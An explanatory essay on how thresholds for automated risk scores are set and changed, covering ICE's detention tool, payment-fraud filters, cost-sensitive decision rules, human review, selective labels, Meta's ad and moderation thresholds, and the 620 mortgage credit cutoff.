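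In June 2017 ICE changed the tool so that it could not recommend release, according to *Memorandum of law in support of motion for a preliminary injunction* (NYCLU, 2020), a court filing published by the New York Civil Liberties Union. The change also put significantly more people into the categories that count as risks. The filing presents the detainees' side in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit that two detainees brought in federal court in New York on behalf of others in their position. It cites sworn testimony from ICE's own witness, who said that the agency had not changed any substantive policy or practice on custody decisions to comply with the court's earlier injunction. The modified tool was still in use in December 2020, according to the detainees' lawyers.

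Officers began to depart from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software changed. Until June, an officer who wanted to detain someone the tool rated safe to release had to override its recommendation. After the change, the tool no longer recommended release, so detaining someone never required overriding it in this way, and an officer who wanted to release someone had to do so without its support.

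In the lending example, with thresholds of 10% and 30%, the software sends 300 of the 1,000 applicants to reviewers. If a programmer deletes the option to approve, the 600 applicants with a 3% risk also go to reviewers, for a total of 900. The edit doesn't change the model or its scores, so a test of the model's accuracy would show nothing wrong.

### A new model behind an old threshold

A vendor can also change how many payments a customer refuses by replacing the model, even if the customer's threshold stays the same. Suppose a shop handles a million payments a month and blocks every payment that scores 75 or more. The old model scores 1.0% of payments that high, so the shop refuses 10,000. The retrained model scores 1.6% that high, so the shop refuses 16,000, an increase of 60%. The increase is easy to overlook on a chart of the approval rate, which only falls from 99.0% to 98.4%.

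The extra refusals may be justified. If both models are calibrated, so that a score of 75 means a 75% chance of fraud, at least 12,000 of the 16,000 blocked payments should be fraudulent, compared with at least 7,500 of the 10,000 before. The new model would be better at picking out fraud, and the shop would have good reason to keep its threshold. But if the shop knows it gets only about 8,000 fraudulent attempts a month, at least about 8,000 of the blocked payments must be honest, and the new model's scores can't be calibrated.

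The shop could respond by raising its threshold until it again refuses 1.0% of payments. This brings the total back to 10,000, but some of the refused payments may be different. If 7,000 of them would be refused under either model, the shop now refuses 3,000 payments it would have accepted under the old model and accepts 3,000 it would have refused. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many payments in each group are fraudulent, which can't be determined from the total.

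OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns customers that custom policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". The upgrades seem to have been infrequent so far, as OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still describes a model from September 2024. But the sample code specifies the "latest" version, so a developer who uses it would presumably get the next model without changing any code.

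Google Cloud doesn't update its adjustable filter for a chat model version it has already released, though it may update the filter for a later version. Developers therefore encounter any change when they move to a new version, and can at least test it then.

Stripe deliberately alters the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models work and to gather data for new ones. A shop's own rule would act on the altered score, so a few payments may be accepted or refused because of an experiment, without the customer or the shop knowing that the payment was part of it.

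Merchants can test a new Radar rule themselves by simulating it on the last six months of payments, or by running it on live payments without acting on the result. They can also apply a block rule to, say, 5% of the payments that match it and expand from there. Customers in that 5% can't get around the block by trying again, because Radar treats repeated attempts at the same transaction the same way.

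These gradual rollouts are available only for rules the merchant writes. Stripe also keeps a 180-day log of rule changes and who made them. If a retrained model raised refusals by 60%, that log would have no entry for it, because nobody had edited the rule.

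## What threshold would the costs of error justify?

A company that knows what its errors cost can calculate a threshold instead of keeping a vendor's default. The calculation needs a calibrated score p, the cost of a false refusal C_r, and the cost of a missed case C_m. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation.

### The cost rule

Suppose a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. Approving it costs p × C_m on average, because the company loses C_m only if the payment turns out to be fraud. Refusing it costs (1 − p) × C_r on average, because the refusal is a mistake only if the payment is honest. Refusing is cheaper when p × C_m is greater than (1 − p) × C_r, which rearranges to:

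p > C_r / (C_r + C_m)

If a false refusal costs $10 and a missed fraud costs $115, the threshold for refusing a payment is a fraud probability of 10 / (10 + 115), or 8%. At exactly 8%, refusing and approving each cost $9.20 on average. Of every 100 payments refused at that score, 92 are honest. Elkan writes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Suppose the company decides that a false refusal costs $20, perhaps because some customers never come back. The threshold rises to 20 / 135, or about 0.148. The company would have refused a payment with a 12% risk before, because refusing it cost $8.80 on average and approving it cost $13.80. Refusing it now costs $17.60, so the company should approve it.

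The effect shows up in the earlier example of 1,000 cases if they are treated as payments with these costs.

| Threshold | Total cost if a false refusal costs $10 | Total cost if a false refusal costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,230 | $8,390 |
| 15% | $6,230 | $7,630 |
| 30% | $7,730 | $8,330 |

Doubling one estimate makes 15% the cheapest of the three thresholds instead of 10%, and 200 people who would have been refused are approved.

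The rule can also be used to infer relative costs from a threshold. A company that refuses at 10% is acting as if a missed case costs nine times as much as a false refusal, even if it has never estimated either cost. At 30%, the ratio is about 2.3. Meta reportedly uses a 95% threshold for banning advertisers for fraud. To justify that threshold, a false refusal would have to cost 19 times as much as a missed case.

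Changing the threshold doesn't require changing the model. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes how a single trained model can serve users with different error costs, and *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes that this suits companies that can't retrain the model they use. A lender that buys its scores can therefore change its threshold when it reassesses its error costs, without the supplier's help.

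### Paying for a review

A company can also pay a person to review the case. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when software should decline to decide. "Reject" in the title refers to declining in this way, so a person may still approve a payment that the software has "rejected" in Chow's sense.

Suppose a review costs d and the reviewer is always right. Approving without a review is cheaper than reviewing when p × C_m is less than d, and refusing without a review is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_r is less than d. Review is therefore the cheapest option when p is between d / C_m and 1 − d / C_r. With the original costs (C_r = $10 and C_m = $115) and a $2 review, the company should send every case with p between 1.7% and 80% to a person.

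The top of the band is high because a $2 check that might avoid a $10 mistake is worthwhile even for a payment that is probably fraudulent. Under the single threshold, software would refuse every payment with a fraud risk above 8%. With cheap, perfect reviews, it would refuse only those above 80%, and people would decide the rest.

Real reviewers make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes the reviewer's error rate in a similar calculation for software that reads financial documents. The table does the same for the payment example, with a reviewer who misjudges 10% of honest payments and 10% of fraudulent ones.

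| Price of a review | Band if the reviewer is always right | Band if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.7% to 80% | 2.9% to 34% |
| $5 | 4.3% to 50% | 5.7% to 20% |
| $8 | 7.0% to 20% | No reviews |

Reviewers' errors narrow the band mostly by lowering its upper limit. A reviewer who looks at payments that are probably fraudulent will sometimes approve a fraudulent one, which costs $115, so letting the software refuse these payments becomes cheaper.

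A reviewer may also learn something true that makes no difference to the decision. If new information lowers the estimated risk of a payment from 40% to 20%, the company should still refuse it at a threshold of 8%. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) tested this with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists, who each looked for five conditions. When the costs put the threshold at one half, the radiologists' readings changed the best action for at least some images in all 25 pairings of a radiologist and a condition. With the same model and readings but a threshold of five-sixths, that happened in only 7 pairings. A company with few reviewers would do better to send them cases where their answer could change the decision than cases where they only know more than the model.

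Chow's band catches only cases with uncertain scores, which leaves another gap. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes uncertain cases from novel ones, which differ from the model's training data. A new kind of fraud may get a score of 1% and pass without review.

Learning to defer is a more flexible approach that trains a model to choose which cases go to a person. The model uses past decisions to estimate where a reviewer is more likely than the software to be right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds unequal error costs and a workload limit for each analyst. Its method reduced the cost of errors in fraud detection by 8.4% on average, in tests with simulated teams of nine analysts. Researchers often have to simulate reviewers because large sets of real human decisions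 are hard to get, according to *FiFAR* (2023), which describes a fraud dataset built for this purpose.

Deferral can also waste information the software has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the software has one clue, the expert has another, and neither clue alone is enough to get every case right. Choosing the better decision-maker for each case still leaves one clue unused.

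### When nobody states the costs

Companies often can't quantify what their errors cost, as *MOBA* (2019) points out for systems with a review option. The paper describes setting limits on errors or on the number of reviews instead.

One alternative is to cap the error rate. A bank might allow fraud in at most 2% of the payments it approves automatically, or refuse at most 1% of honest customers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, study a version that guarantees an error level on the automated cases, so nobody has to specify the cost of a review. The choice of limit still matters a great deal. When Deng tightened the limit on fraud among approved e-commerce payments from 2% to 0.1%, the share of payments software could handle fell from 84% to zero.

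A precision target instead limits mistakes among the people refused. At 95% precision, 95 of every 100 refusals are correct. This is an average, so a system can meet it while refusing some people whose own scores are much lower. Suppose a company receives 100 payments with a 99% risk of fraud and 20 with a 75% risk. If it refuses all 120, about 114 will be fraudulent, or 95%. Yet each of the 20 customers at 75% has a one in four chance of being honest. If fraudsters send another 100 payments at 99%, the company can refuse 20 more customers at 75% and still meet its target.

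The third common rule is to act on as many cases as the staff can handle. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) adjusts the cost threshold to fit such a limit. Suppose a fraud team can review 50 payments a day, starting with the highest scores, and the shop approves everything else. On a quiet day, a payment with a 12% risk may be among the top 50, and an analyst may cancel it. On a busy day, 50 riskier payments come first and the same payment goes through without review. If the shop instead refuses suspicious payments that nobody has time to review, it refuses the customer on the busy day.

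A company that hires enough reviewers for an average day would have too few on some days. In Deng's e-commerce test, about 24% of payments needed human review on average, but on almost 9% of the simulated days more than 30% did.

A quota has the same effect on loans. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lender Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applications for small loans in Spain. Suppose the lender in the earlier example always approves the safest 800 of every 1,000 applicants. In that example, it approves everyone with a 3% or 12% risk. If the next 1,000 applicants include 800 people at 3% and 200 at 12%, the lender refuses everyone at 12%, although they are no riskier than the 12% applicants it approved before. Under the cost rule, each applicant's result would depend only on their own score.

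A quota can be reasonable, since a lender may have limited money to lend. But under a quota, a refused applicant who asks what to improve may get an answer that is wrong by the following week.

### Whose costs count?

The cost rule finds the cheapest threshold for whoever supplies the cost figures. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it "annoys a customer". The example leaves out the customer's loss, such as a missed flight or an unpaid bill, and the shop's lost sale, so the bank and the shop could calculate different thresholds for the same payment.

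Kozodoi and colleagues estimate a lender's profit in a similar way. They assume an average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33%, so the lender earns about $65 if the borrower repays. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, including interest, it loses about $155. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 65 / (65 + 155), or about 30%.

Suppose a good applicant who is refused has to borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of $65. Counting that loss raises C_r to $130 and the threshold to about 46%. But default can hurt borrowers too, through fees, debt collection and a damaged credit record. If we value that harm at $100, C_m rises to $255 and the threshold falls back to about 34%. Counting the applicant's interests therefore doesn't always mean approving many more people, and the result depends on amounts that lenders have little reason to measure.

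### One threshold for different cases

The costs of an error also vary from one case to the next. In Elkan's example, the bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent payment it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, because this may prevent further fraud. With the $20 cost of annoying a customer, these figures give a different threshold for each payment size:

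| Payment | Refuse above |
|---|---|
| $20 | 34% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 4% |

A payment with a 10% risk should go through if it is for $100 and be refused if it is for $1,000. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) recommends a separate threshold for each case when the amounts at stake differ like this. Limits based on the number of frauds don't account for the amounts. In Deng's test on European card payments, fraud's share of the money approved automatically was about three times its share of the number of payments approved.

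The score may also be calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups, and Lonkar notes that a common measure of calibration can hide this. Suppose 200 payments all score 10%, and 20 of them are fraudulent, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. If 100 of the payments come from customers who have recently moved house, and only 4 of those are fraudulent, the true risk is 4% for that group and 16% for the others. At a threshold of 8%, the company refuses all 200 payments. Refusing the customers who moved costs it $960 in false refusals, while approving them would have cost $460 in fraud. Those customers are refused because of the other group's risk, and the company is $500 worse off.

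If the scores aren't reliable probabilities, the formula can give the wrong threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold then can't guarantee error rates. Some models rank cases well but give scores that are too close to 0 or 1. For these, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment. If a company knows how past cases turned out, it can try many thresholds on them and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

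### Outcomes that refusals hide

An institution usually doesn't know how the cases it refused would have turned out. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains this with bail decisions, where a judge has to release a defendant before the court can find out whether they will return. Lenders face the same gap, as described earlier. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes it in payments, where a company may find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if nobody declined it.

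This distorts any later change to the threshold. Suppose the lender in the earlier example lowers its threshold from 15% to 10%. A manager can report the 24 defaults this avoids but can't list the 176 good borrowers it turns away. With the payment example's costs, the lender saves $2,760 on defaults and loses $1,760 on false refusals, so the change is worthwhile. If each false refusal costs $20 instead, false refusals cost the lender $3,520 and the change is a mistake, but the manager still sees the same 24 avoided defaults.

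Going back to 15% would look like a failure, because the defaults would return. A company that adjusts its threshold after every visible loss will therefore tend to become stricter, even if strictness is costing it money.

Missing outcomes can also make a lender too confident. At Monedo, 39% of accepted applicants fell at least three months behind. The company also approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused, and 66% of their loans went bad. A model tested only on accepted customers is tested on a less risky group than the people who apply. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on accepted customers predicted that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. A lender that relied on the 1% figure might loosen its threshold far too much.

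Missing outcomes for refused applicants can change which model looks best. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) studied 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, of which only 53,367 became loans with a known outcome. On those loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the smallest errors in its worst 5% of predictions. After Mansouri added estimated outcomes for the refused applicants, that model had the largest, and two of the three comparisons between models were reversed. The estimates are uncertain. None of the almost 181,000 applicants with credit scores below 660 got a loan, so Mansouri had to extrapolate their outcomes from people with better scores.

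*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) identifies this as a general limit on statistical corrections, most of which assume that everyone had some chance of approval. Giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones can't help if none exist. Even an accepted applicant with the same file as a refused one may not be comparable if the underwriter based the refusal on unrecorded information, such as something said in an interview.

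### Partial remedies

Lenders most often use reject inference, which means guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Crook and Banasik tested a key assumption behind this practice in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine methods using Monedo's random sample. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter did worst, much worse than ignoring them. Their own method did best, reducing the share of bad loans among those approved from 23.9% to 22.1%. They found refused applications more useful for testing a model than for training it.

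Another approach is to see how refused applicants repaid other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does this for mortgage applicants, using their later record on other kinds of credit. The method works only for people who borrowed elsewhere, and a person may repay a small card balance but struggle with a mortgage. Some lenders also can't realistically buy this information from credit bureaus, according to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019).

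Differences between decision-makers can also help. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's releases reveal something about people whom a strict judge would have detained. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used such differences among New York City bail judges to make more accurate predictions. A lender could do the same with its underwriters, but not if software applies one threshold to everyone.

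Sometimes the outcome exists but the company hasn't collected it. Mansouri hid the outcomes of some LendingClub loans and then recovered about 16% of them, choosing those that would narrow the uncertainty most. This removed 61% of the estimated uncertainty in a typical run, compared with 16% for choosing at random. The method can't be used for loans that nobody made, because they have no outcomes to recover.

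A lender can measure its false refusals most directly by approving a small random sample of the people its threshold would refuse, as Monedo did. Most of Monedo's randomly approved loans went bad, so the evidence was expensive. A repaid loan also shows only that a refusal would have been a mistake, not how much it would have harmed the borrower.

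## Who sets thresholds in practice, and under what pressures?

Few organisations explain publicly how they chose a threshold. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, appeals and research on old lending data. These sources show people choosing thresholds under pressure from revenue, regulators, emergencies and staff shortages, and they rarely mention the cost formula.

### Meta's advertisers

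Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells advertising space by auction, and its software first estimates the chance that each bidder is a fraudster. Meta bans an advertiser for fraud only if that estimate is at least 95%, according to internal documents obtained by Reuters. Below 95%, a likely scammer has to pay more to win an auction, under a "penalty bid" policy that Meta introduced in 2024. The Reuters stories, from November and December 2025, appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

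Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, paid such a penalty. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, but kept selling it ads at higher prices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

The limits also varied with an advertiser's spending. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and keep advertising. A cost-based rule could justify part of that gap, because wrongly banning a large advertiser loses more revenue, but a large fraudster also reaches more victims. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

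### What a 95% bar implies

Under the cost formula, a 95% bar on a calibrated score implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. The price penalty complicates that inference because the formula compares a ban with acceptance on ordinary terms, which a suspected fraudster just below 95% doesn't get. Such an advertiser wins fewer auctions, so fewer people see its ads, and it pays Meta more for each ad it places.

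Suppose a wrongful ban costs Meta $100 and accepting a fraudster on ordinary terms costs it $50. With no penalty available, the threshold for a ban would be 100 / 150, or about 67%. If Meta can impose a penalty that cuts the cost of a missed fraudster to $5, but also loses $5 whenever it penalises an honest advertiser, who then spends less, the threshold rises. Banning an honest advertiser is now $95 worse than penalising it, and penalising a fraudster is $5 worse than banning it, so the threshold is 95 / 100, or 95%. A company could therefore set a 95% threshold while considering a wrongful ban only twice as costly as accepting a fraudster on ordinary terms.

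If Meta already used the 95% bar before 2024, though, the penalty can't be why it chose that number. Both calculations also count only Meta's costs, so money that users lose to a scam affects the threshold only if Meta bears some of the loss, for example through a fine.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues in a legal complaint against Meta that the penalty means Meta earns more from riskier advertisers. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and overall advertising revenue fell slightly. Both accounts can be true, since Meta could earn more from each suspicious ad while selling fewer.

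### The limit on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers also wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager overseeing the work noted that this allowance included revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking harmless ones by mistake. Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

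If Meta did enforce such a limit, it would have worked quite differently from a threshold, because stopping a real scam would count against the allowance just as a mistake would. A more accurate model therefore wouldn't give the team much more room. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, according to another internal document. An allowance of $135 million is less than 4% of that. The team could have stopped more ads if other advertisers bought the freed space, because Meta would then lose only the difference in price.

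Meta's targets give some support to Stone's reply. After presenting an enforcement plan to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in October 2024, executives set a target for reducing the share of revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. It was to fall from Meta's estimate of 10.1% for 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop of 2.8 percentage points is hard to reconcile with a strict 0.15% cap on all enforcement unless Meta expected other ads to replace most of the revenue. Stone also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but he didn't provide it.

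Revenue also affected decisions about particular accounts. In May 2025, Meta staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came through agencies whose ads got special protection. If software flagged one, it stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

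The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, a tenth of the total, and wanted to check first that the advertising growth staff wouldn't object. The growth staff may have had no formal say over enforcement, but asking for their agreement gave them, in practice, the power to refuse the bans. Stone said that the numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

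Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, suggested a different threshold in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025). Meta could measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and drop the agencies above a set rate. Agencies would then bear the consequences of recruiting bad customers, though honest clients of a dropped agency would have to find another one.

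### How a regulator can change the calculation

Meta expected up to $1 billion in fines over scam ads. According to a document from November 2024, $3.5 billion in half-yearly revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement, and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that waiting for regulators was company policy.

Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers there and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, which raised the cost of a missed case in the cost formula. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

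The effect was limited to Taiwan. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser there, its system showed that advertiser's ads more often in other countries, and an internal document acknowledged that the harm would move with them. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way.

California's Santa Clara County sued Meta in May 2026, accusing it of knowingly profiting from scam ads, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026). Rhode Island made the same accusation in October, becoming the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. In September, Meta asked a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according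 to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

Meta has also expanded identity checks. According to PPC Land (2026), it wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Verification doesn't change the 95% threshold, but it makes bans more effective because a banned fraudster can't simply return under an invented name.

### Posts after 7 October 2023

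Violent content surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and within days Meta lowered its thresholds, the confidence its software needed before removing a post, for content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, described the change in two rulings that December. The lower thresholds covered graphic violence, according to *Al-Shifa Hospital*, and hate speech, incitement and bullying, according to *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*.

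Meta told the Board that it had put safety first. The lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts when it had too few human reviewers, but more likely to remove harmless ones. To reduce the effect of mistakes, Meta did not give accounts "strikes", which can lead to suspension, when it removed copies of videos it had already banned.

Meta managers turned up the automatic filters on Instagram comments, then turned them up again for the Palestinian territories alone, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). The first change lowered the threshold from 80% to 40% across the region, and the second lowered it to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Journal's reporting.

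If the score is calibrated, a threshold of 80% implies that hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a hostile one visible, while a threshold of 25% implies that leaving a hostile comment visible is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one. Meta therefore reversed its priorities for these users within weeks, at least on paper.

Meta said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get results similar to other places. To even out how much hostile content remained, its software would hide a comment from the Palestinian territories that scored 30% but leave a comment from Lebanon with the same score visible. Some employees objected that this contradicted Meta's public promise to apply its rules equally around the world.

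The scores may also have been less reliable where the threshold was lowest. An audit Meta commissioned found that its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, according to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). Meta had also acknowledged internally that, for lack of data, it had not put its classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew to work on Instagram comments, so changing that classifier's threshold would have had no effect on Hebrew comments.

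The rulings and the newspapers describe slightly different policies. Meta told the Oversight Board that the lower thresholds applied to Israel and Gaza in every language, while the newspapers' 25% figure concerned Palestinian comments. Meta may have set different thresholds for removing posts and for hiding comments.

The Al-Shifa case involved a video of dead and injured people after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it in November 2023. Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers rated the video as very likely to break the rules, so the appeal depended on the same kind of evidence as the removal. After the Board took the case, Meta decided it should have left the video up behind a warning screen.

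Meta had presented the lower thresholds as temporary, but by 11 December, nine weeks after the attack, it hadn't restored the old ones. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional measures, but not that safety justified removing graphic posts meant to draw attention to possible war crimes. It also found that withholding strikes wasn't enough to protect the people who posted them.

### Higher confidence from January 2025

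In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would raise the threshold for its filters, requiring "much higher confidence" before they removed content. He acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result. For less severe violations, Meta would mostly wait for a user to report a post.

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the reduction passed 75% in the following quarter.

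The drop in mistakes wasn't due to the higher thresholds alone. Meta also switched off systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It removed less content overall too, which reduces mistakes by itself. If a platform goes from removing 1,000 posts a day, 15% of them wrongly, to removing 400, 9% of them wrongly, its daily mistakes fall by 76%, from 150 to 36, but the share of removals that are correct rises only from 85% to 91%.

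Meta's later figures measure precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. People check a sample of removals to produce these figures, and Meta notes that they sometimes make mistakes.

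Precision reveals nothing about the harmful posts that stayed up. For those, Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people see breaks the rules. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed the most:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More such content shared, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
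| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The fourth-quarter figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Prevalence roughly tripled over the whole period, but Meta changed its measurement method during that time, so nobody can attribute the whole increase to higher thresholds. The clearest evidence of the trade-off comes from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta reported that its changes to reduce mistakes had increased violent content on Facebook, and then took further steps to limit the increase.

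Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and Meta attributed the increase to a spike in March. Meta reported little change for most other kinds of content. If the measurements are right, many of the old removals prevented little harm.

A better model can also reduce one kind of error without a matching increase in the other. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity on Facebook that its older systems had missed, and the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Precision across all kinds of content stayed at about 91%.

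### The 620 credit score

US mortgage lenders took a credit score cut-off of 620 from the companies that buy their loans. Credit scores became common in the mid-1990s, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored buyers, issued guidelines that cautioned lenders against borrowers with FICO scores below 620. Lenders built their own procedures around this rule of thumb.

Economists later found in the loan records that borrowers just above the cut-off of 620 defaulted more often than borrowers just below it, although a slightly higher score should mean a slightly lower risk. Lenders probably examined applicants below 620 more carefully and approved only the better ones. The economists disagreed about why lenders relaxed their checks at 620.

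Keys and colleagues pointed to private investors. Many lenders sold their loans to investment banks, which pooled them and sold shares in the pools, a practice called securitization. These investors had adopted 620 as well, so a loan to a borrower scoring 621 was easier to sell than one to a borrower scoring 619. A lender that expected to sell a loan had less reason to check whether the borrower would repay. On this view, the jump in defaults shows that securitization made lenders careless.

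Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, traced the cut-off to guidelines written for lenders. They found that at credit score cut-offs, lenders changed how carefully they checked applicants even where the chance of selling the loan stayed the same. If so, the jump in defaults reflects a rule about when to check closely, and it can't be used to tell whether securitization made lenders careless. An earlier version of their paper, *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offers a simple model in which such a rule makes sense for a lender. Close checks cost money, so a lender may reserve them for applicants whose scores suggest more risk.

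Keys and colleagues objected that this analysis mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, Bubb and Kaufman responded by examining three groups separately: loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; loans made in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed; and "jumbo" loans, which are too large for either company to buy. They still found sudden changes at the cut-offs.

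The 2008–2009 loans are particularly hard to explain by the demands of private investors, because few such investors were left. The jumbo loans suggest that lenders followed the guideline even for mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy. Selling loans may still have affected how careful lenders were, but the jump at the cut-off is poor evidence that it did.

The difference matters less to applicants than to economists. Under either explanation, someone with a score of 619 faced closer checks because the lender had taken its cut-off from elsewhere. A FICO score is also a ranking, so the risk at 620 could change from one decade to the next while the cut-off stayed the same.

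Fannie Mae kept the minimum credit score in its software until November 2025, when it also ended a rule that joint applicants needed an average score of 620, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score for loans* (2025). Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called the change a big deal for consumers but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. Underwriting would change little if the software's broader assessment already refused most people below 620, but then relatively few consumers would gain.

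Some fixed minimums survived. Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*, a notice to the lenders whose loans the company buys, still lists a minimum score of 620 for RefiNow, a Fannie Mae refinancing product. Pennymac did follow Fannie Mae in removing a minimum of 720 for borrowers with seven to ten mortgaged properties who were financing a second home or an investment property.

### When staff numbers set the cut-off

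Who gets through sometimes depends on how many staff are available. In October 2023, Meta decided to allow videos of hostages being kidnapped if people shared them to condemn the attack or raise awareness. Telling those posts from celebrations of the attack required human judgment, and Meta wasn't sure it had enough reviewers. From about 20 October, it allowed the videos only from accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review. It extended the permission to everyone else on 16 November, when it decided it had the capacity.

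For almost four weeks, two people could post the same video for the same purpose and get different results. The Oversight Board found that Meta should have extended the exception to everyone sooner.

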